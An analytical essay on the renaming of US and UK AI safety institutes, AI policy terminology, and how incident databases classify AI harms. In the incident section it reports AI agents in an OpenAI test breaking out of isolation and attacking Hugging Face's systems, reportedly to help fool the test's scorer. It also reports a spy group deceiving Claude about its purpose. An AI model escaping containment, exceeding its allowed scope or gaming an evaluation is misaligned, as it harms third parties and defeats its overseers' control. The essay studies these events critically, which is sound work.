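Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Paulo Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie is right that the government kept a unit to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. But Carvao's reading fits the rest of the statement better, because promoting American technology abroad is a new aim unrelated to preventing harm.

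| | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| UK priorities | Dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, system safety and security, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime; risks from models themselves; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| UK publications | Early case studies on misuse and bias | The government promised evidence on the most serious risks |
| UK teams | Researchers from the Frontier AI Taskforce | A new criminal misuse team with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists |
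| UK grants | Up to £200,000 each for research on systemic safety | The Alignment Project, about £15 million in all |
| US priorities | The science of AI safety | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons; foreign systems; voluntary standards |
| US publications | A strategy based on AI safety | Reports on particular systems, which stopped in 2026; a draft on testing methods |
| US teams and partners | A consortium of more than 280 organisations | The same consortium with a new name and six task groups |

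The earlier British grants in the table were for what the AI Security Institute called systemic safety, meaning AI's wider effects on society, beyond what any one model can do. The later fund was for alignment. One grant programme from each period isn't enough to show that funding for systemic safety stopped.

### Policy first, then the name

Before the US AI Safety Institute was renamed, NIST sent the institute's partner scientists a new agreement that removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired article, reported that the agreement also asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The new agreement used "bias" to mean political slant instead of unfair treatment.

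The British government announced the name and the priorities on the same day, so the timing can't show whether one led to the other. Other events suggest that both followed from a wider policy. A few days earlier, at the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had called for less regulation of AI, and Kyle "struck a very similar note", according to another Fortune (2025) article. Kyle's announcement also presented the institute as a way to build public confidence and speed up the adoption of AI.

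Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute under both names, said its focus had been on security "from the start". The 2023 paper partly supports him. It included security in the remit and promised to use experts from the defence and intelligence world, but it also included discrimination, which his description leaves out.

Even if policy determined the name, the name could still affect what people do afterwards. A security institute may attract more job applications from cybersecurity specialists and fewer from sociologists who study discrimination. To measure this effect, researchers would need records of job applications and grant proposals rather than press releases. They could compare how these changed after the renaming with how they changed over the same period at a similar institute that kept "safety" in its name.

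In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. Some of the earlier work continued, as NIST was also restarting the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another group has "bias" in its title and works on misinformation, but its stated goal is to help intelligence analysts use language models.

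NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* say that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue". They also limit what members may say publicly about the consortium to a fixed statement, which refers to the "innovative and secure" development of AI but does not include the word "safety". A researcher who searched members' announcements for that word might therefore mistake compliance with NIST's rule for a decision to stop working on safety.

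### Summits without "safety" and the European code

International summits also dropped "safety" from their main titles. France followed the Bletchley and Seoul meetings with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. France had chosen its title in 2024, before Trump returned to power, so his return doesn't fully explain the change. A broader title also suits a host who wants to discuss jobs, investment and access to technology.

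The scientific report that grew out of Bletchley added "safety" to its title while the summits were dropping the word. The British government had commissioned it as a "State of the Science" report, but it became the *International AI Safety Report* and kept that title for its 2026 edition, published just before the Indian summit. Judging by summit titles alone would therefore exaggerate how far governments had abandoned the term.

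The Paris declaration also shows that a declaration's title is a poor guide to which governments agree with its contents. It called for responsible AI development, but neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Days later, Britain refocused its AI safety institute on security.

The European Union (EU) took another route and wrote its definition into law. Its AI Act defines "systemic risk" by the reach and capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and by their possible effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A code of practice from July 2025 offers companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements for these models. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

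- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination isn't on the compulsory list, so a company would have to decide whether it was serious and widespread enough to count. Loss of control has a more secure place in the code than in CAISI's remit, and the code, unlike a British minister's letter, is connected to legal duties.

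### The argument about military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that imprecise talk about AI safety could lower the standards for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They use "safety" in the engineering sense.

Their argument starts with risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. In a town of 50,000 people near a reactor, that would allow five deaths a year. He wanted designers to aim for 10⁻⁸, or one death in 2,000 years. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives this target as 0.1 deaths a year per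 million people. That is actually 10⁻⁷, or one death in the town every 200 years.)

Starr thought engineers should estimate the risks and let the public's representatives decide how much risk to accept. He also distinguished between risk to society as a whole and risk to each person. Someone who cares about individuals will think it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the total time is the same. In his view, armies and autocratic governments give too much weight to society as a whole, while democracies consider both.

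Governments have not agreed on thresholds like these for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own instead, citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify rapid military adoption. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" still sound reassuring but no longer refer to the strict methods that engineers meant by them.

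"Safety evidence" can mean different things for the same system. For software that suggests targets to an army, it could mean showing that engineers followed the American military standard MIL-STD-882, which requires them to eliminate hazards where possible, reduce the others and compare the remaining risk with a threshold for acceptable risk. It could also mean a supplier's report that a red team failed to get bomb-making instructions out of the model. That report would not show how often the software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle.

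Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. Software might make fewer mistakes overall than a tired analyst but misidentify every bus with a particular paint scheme. They add that lower standards could weaken the army that adopts them, since an enemy could exploit the software's flaws. Civilian standards could suffer too, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other.

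This account explains convincingly how a loose definition could do harm, but its step from terminology to procurement is weak. Showing that standards have fallen would require an example of a military system that officials approved on the weaker evidence and would otherwise have rejected. The argument also fits companies that sell to armies better than it fits everyone who worries about extinction, since some of them, such as MIRI, want AI development to stop.

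The British renaming brought the dispute closer to government. In its response, the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists as a sign that the government was turning to using frontier AI in defence. Kyle's official description was narrower. He wrote that the scientists would help assess what advanced AI can do in fields with both peaceful and military uses. Testing whether a model could help a terrorist make a weapon is different from approving that model for an army. But the British institute could be asked to do both, and the commitment in its founding paper not to certify any system as safe would then be an important safeguard.

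### Every system becomes "super intelligence"

Official US definitions grew narrower during 2026. A presidential order that summer, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, directed officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". Oddly, a model that was highly capable in biology but poor at hacking might not qualify under this wording. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still used the language of safety, promising the "best and safest tech".

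In September, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), the accord asks companies to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their frontier models and to guard against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access. Each company is supposed to have an internal monitoring team, outside assessors and an independent board committee. The accord covers a model's own behaviour more clearly than CAISI's 2025 list did, because it includes alignment.

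But the accord is voluntary, and each company could choose which meaning of "alignment" to report on. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a December report from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies have promised to set up their teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and an oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors' choice of what to measure will be better evidence of how the accord defines safety than its title.

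On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. The clinic's prescribing assistant would therefore count as super intelligence, although Bostrom had used the word for an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Officials had 60 days to propose a new definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

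Trump's order changed the name of a whole technology but left its legal scope alone, whereas Kyle changed the British institute's stated scope while insisting that its work would stay the same. A new name alone evidently need not change the work, at least at first. When the Pentagon renamed its AI office in November, it said existing programmes would continue, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* also reports that Marine Corps guidance left the rules on security, privacy and responsible use as they were.

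CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its more serious problems began before the name change. It had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, and in August, a month before the order, Congress was asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, found in November that the center had no permanent leader and was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political interference with the center's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money.

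These facts matter more to the center's capacity to test models than the words in its name, and none of them would appear in a remit. In October, a White House official gave The Information another reason for moving three senior officials to the White House, blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That could make the center's existence more secure, though a law can't guarantee that it publishes its findings.

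The order has also made official documents harder to use as evidence. NIST created a web page about AI in 2017 and edited it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order. The page is now called *Super intelligence* (2017), so a historian who relied on its title and original date might think NIST was working on superintelligence in 2017. An article on NASA's website by Tara Friesen, *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), has the same problem.

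On 24 November, the center released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. "Uplift" is the extra ability someone gains from using a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack. It is a standard topic in misuse research, but a title search for "AI" or "safety" would miss this draft.

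## Incidents and how they are classified

A government can decide in advance which harms its institute will look for, but people who keep incident databases start with a report of something that went wrong and must record what caused it. Their work therefore tests whether people can apply categories such as accident and misuse to real events.

### How databases record causes

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered risks from other people's lists and frameworks. By March 2026 their collection, which MIT hosts, held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They give each risk three codes for its cause:

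- entity: whether a human or an AI system takes the decision or action that causes it
- intent: whether it is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal
- timing: whether it arises before or after the system reaches its users

Each code also has an "other" option, for risks that fit both descriptions or that the original document left vague.

The repository lists risks that people have described, whether or not they have ever caused harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports of actual events, and software has given 988 of them the same three codes.

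| Code | Published risks (1,480 coded) | Reported incidents (988 coded) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 38% | 28% |
| AI | 42% | 71% |
| Other entity | 20% | 1% |
| Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Other intent | 30% | 1% |
| Before deployment | 13% | 2% |
| After deployment | 62% | 97% |
| Other timing | 25% | 1% |

Slattery and colleagues left 245 of their 1,725 entries without causal codes. In 136 cases the original text gave too little information, and 87 entries, such as one that read only "Governance - Regulation", did not meet their definition of a risk. Other descriptions were too broad to code.

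Only about 1% of the incidents fall under "other", but this may be due more to the software that classified them than to the incidents being much easier to classify. In an earlier exercise, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, pairs of human coders from CSET classified about 100 incidents. They marked 24 as unclear on whether the harm was accidental or deliberate, and 22 as unclear on the cause within the AI system. The two sets of incidents differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a language model may well pick a category where a careful person would mark the incident as unclear.

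CSET's coders classified causes under DeepMind's three technical headings and found failures of specification in 45 incidents, robustness in 35 and assurance in 16. Including unclear cases, the total is 118 for about 100 incidents, because some incidents had more than one cause. By 2024 CSET had classified 214 incidents under a later scheme that focuses on types of harm, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). A third scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the same database, so one event can have several official descriptions.

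The MIT intent code does not specify whose intent it records. The database lists 416 incidents as intentional but attributes only 281 to a human, so it lists something other than a person as the main cause of at least 135 intentional incidents. Some of these may be scams in which a criminal used a fake video and the software recorded the AI system that made the video as the cause. Measuring misuse by counting the incidents attributed to humans would miss these scams.

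The MIT scheme also sorts incidents into seven domains. One is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", while discrimination and malicious use fall under separate domains. A reader who equated AI safety with the first of these would count 261 of the 988 incidents, or 26%. Almost all of the incidents would be relevant under the Safety Conception, which includes every kind of harm from AI.

The OECD sorts events mainly by whether harm has happened. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so. Harm includes violations of human rights and labour rights as well as injury and damage to property. Sorting by harm avoids arguments about intent, but it puts a scammer's deepfake and a robot's faulty sensor in the same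 category. One entry, about funding for AI-enabled weapons, is classed as a hazard because, according to the monitor's automatic explanation, nobody had yet reported any harm.

The monitor finds events in the news and uses language models to classify them. It classifies an event as a hazard if most articles about it describe a hazard, even if the software first labelled it an incident. The methodology gives the daily output as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. Globaia's *Already Happening* puts the total at over 14,000 entries and compares it with over 1,700 in the MIT repository, which lists risks, not events.

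### How often coders agree

Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, and they have not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test for incidents, in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from reports. Agreement was only 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under the EU's AI Act, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

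For causes, the study compared the labels from eight language models with those the two reviewers agreed on after discussion. All eight models matched these final labels more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other. This test is easier than it sounds. If two reviewers initially agree on 70% of labels and each prevails in half of the disagreements, each matches 85% of the final labels. A model that matched 75% would beat the 70% baseline but still be less accurate than either reviewer.

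Ten incidents is also a very small sample. The researchers used these incidents to adjust their instructions for the EU risk levels, then reported better results on the same 10. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

### What reaches the databases

An older edition of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of incidents as intentional, compared with 42% of the 988 incidents. Its other figures imply a total of about 1,200. If that total included the 988 with their classifications unchanged, nearly nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be classed as intentional. The classifier had probably changed, as well as the set of incidents.

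The MIT AI Risk Repository also reports that the share of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen. About half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Misuse may be growing faster than other harms, but it may also be reported more often because deepfakes of famous people make good news stories. The databases probably undercount discrimination compared with fraud, because people who lose their savings to a fake video know that something has happened to them, while victims of hidden discrimination often don't.

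Editors' interests affect the counts too. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which Atherton (2026) sorts into 10 groups in *AI Incident Roundup*. The largest groups are fraud, with 27 incidents, and political manipulation, with 25. But 14 of those 25 are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. His search made the database more complete, but he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

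The OECD monitor is similarly limited because it can find only what news outlets publish. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how media attention shifts between 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks. A rising share of coverage for cyberattacks could mean that there are more attacks or that journalists are more interested in them.

### Four cases

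In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude for much of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said the group had given the model false information about the purpose of the work.

No such group was behind the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws when hundreds of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had done and written. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, and took no payment from OpenAI. They had six days on its premises and more than a thousand unedited transcripts. Their review is therefore better evidence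 than a company's own account, but it was restricted because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the findings, though they say they noted any important removal.

The third case is a lawsuit over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, his parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thoughts and failed to intervene when he said he intended to die. They are suing in California for damages and stronger safeguards for minors.

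The last is the risk classification system from the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had discriminated by using applicants' nationality in the system.

In the table, alignment means that a system tries to behave as its developer or operator intends. A "yes" under robustness, alignment or assurance means that the property failed.

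| | Espionage with Claude | Attack on Hugging Face | Death in Lebanon | Dutch benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No: the spies intended the harm | Yes: no person intended the attack | Yes, if the claims are true: nobody meant the boy to die | Partly: officials wanted to catch fraud, but they chose to use nationality |
| Misuse | Yes: people used the model to spy | No: nobody asked the agents to attack | Disputed: OpenAI blamed misuse in a similar case | Doubtful: officials did not set out to punish innocent families |
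| Robustness | Yes: safeguards failed against a disguised purpose | Yes: many agents behaved unacceptably when their tasks were impossible | Alleged: the safeguards did not work when he needed them | No: the system went wrong on ordinary applications |
| Alignment | Doubtful: the model had false information about the work | Yes: agents took part although they recognised it was out of bounds | Unclear: training may have rewarded agreeing with users | No: the system used criteria its operators had chosen |
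| Assurance | Unclear: it depends on what Anthropic's tests had shown | Yes: OpenAI relied on isolation that did not hold | Unclear: it depends on what tests with young users had shown | Yes: nobody had shown that families were safe from false accusations |
| Structural harm | Weak: states compete, but this group could have chosen not to spy | Partly: agents drew one another in, but OpenAI could have stopped the test | Unclear: it would take evidence of pressure to release the product early | Yes: harsh fraud policy and poor means of appeal turned suspicions into debts |

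Several of the unclear marks could become a yes or a no if someone published the right documents. The doubtful marks are harder to settle because they depend on definitions. For example, if alignment meant doing what is morally right, the Dutch system would fail, and Claude might too, for helping the spies.

The MIT codes fit the espionage best. Its cause was human and intentional, and it happened after deployment. That combination is the most common in the repository, covering 18% of risks. The attack on Hugging Face fits badly. The agents meant to break in, but OpenAI didn't mean them to, so a coder could mark the attack as intentional or unintentional. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, which puts the attack before deployment even though it reached another company's working systems. Whichever intent the coder chooses, the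 resulting combination, with an AI system as the cause, covers no more than about 2% of the repository's risks. Most of the lists that Slattery and colleagues drew on would have done little to prepare anyone for such an attack, and only 7% of their sources covered risks from several AI systems interacting.

In the Dutch case, a coder could attribute the harm to the officials who selected nationality as a criterion, to the system that applied it, or to "other", the option meant for this kind of interaction. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between human and AI simplifies how such harms arise.

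Four such different cases can show that the categories overlap, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of well-documented incidents and several people to classify each one.

### What each label asks for

The companies involved in the July attack described it in different ways. Hugging Face first treated it as a security breach by an unknown intruder and went to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record still expected questions about liability. A company can owe compensation even for damage it did not intend.

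Modal, a hosting company whose service the agents had also used, described a misconfiguration. Its technology chief, quoted in Willison (2026), said that a customer had left its own part of the service open to anyone and that Modal's platform was not compromised. On this account, only the customer has something to fix. Willison, a software developer, classifies the whole incident under "accidental cyberattacks", a label for attacks without a human attacker.

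OpenAI called its models' actions "unintended" and drew lessons for both security and alignment. The security lessons lead to stronger barriers and better monitoring, and the alignment lessons lead to changes in training. OpenAI would need both, because a stronger barrier does not change what an agent will try, and nobody can yet be certain that training has removed such behaviour.

OpenAI's account also shows a failure of assurance. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but they advised that it could continue. Agents then caused an outage in early July. The company closed some of the gaps and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the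 company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. Classifying the attack as a failure of assurance places responsibility on the people who ran the test, whatever the agents were trying to do.

The cause of the agents' behaviour was also disputed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that agents had realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but had joined mainly because they expected it to help the group find ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, the first account describes a mistake and the second misalignment. The transcripts are the better evidence because they record the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, though written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced a model.

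Even the second account doesn't explain where the behaviour came from. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Until one is finished, the term "misalignment" describes the agents' behaviour better than it explains the cause.

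Classifying the Dutch scandal as discrimination suggests removing nationality from the system, whereas classifying it as a structural harm suggests changing benefits law and appeals, which no software developer could do.

Labels affect lawsuits over chatbots even more directly. In an earlier case, the parents of a 16-year-old in California argued that ChatGPT's design was defective. OpenAI told the court that the harm was due at least partly to the boy's misuse of the product. A finding of defective design would make the company pay and probably change the design, while a finding of misuse would shift responsibility to the user. But Guide 51, the handbook for people who write standards, includes reasonably foreseeable misuse in a risk assessment, as well as intended use. A company that offers a chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some of them will talk to it about suicide.
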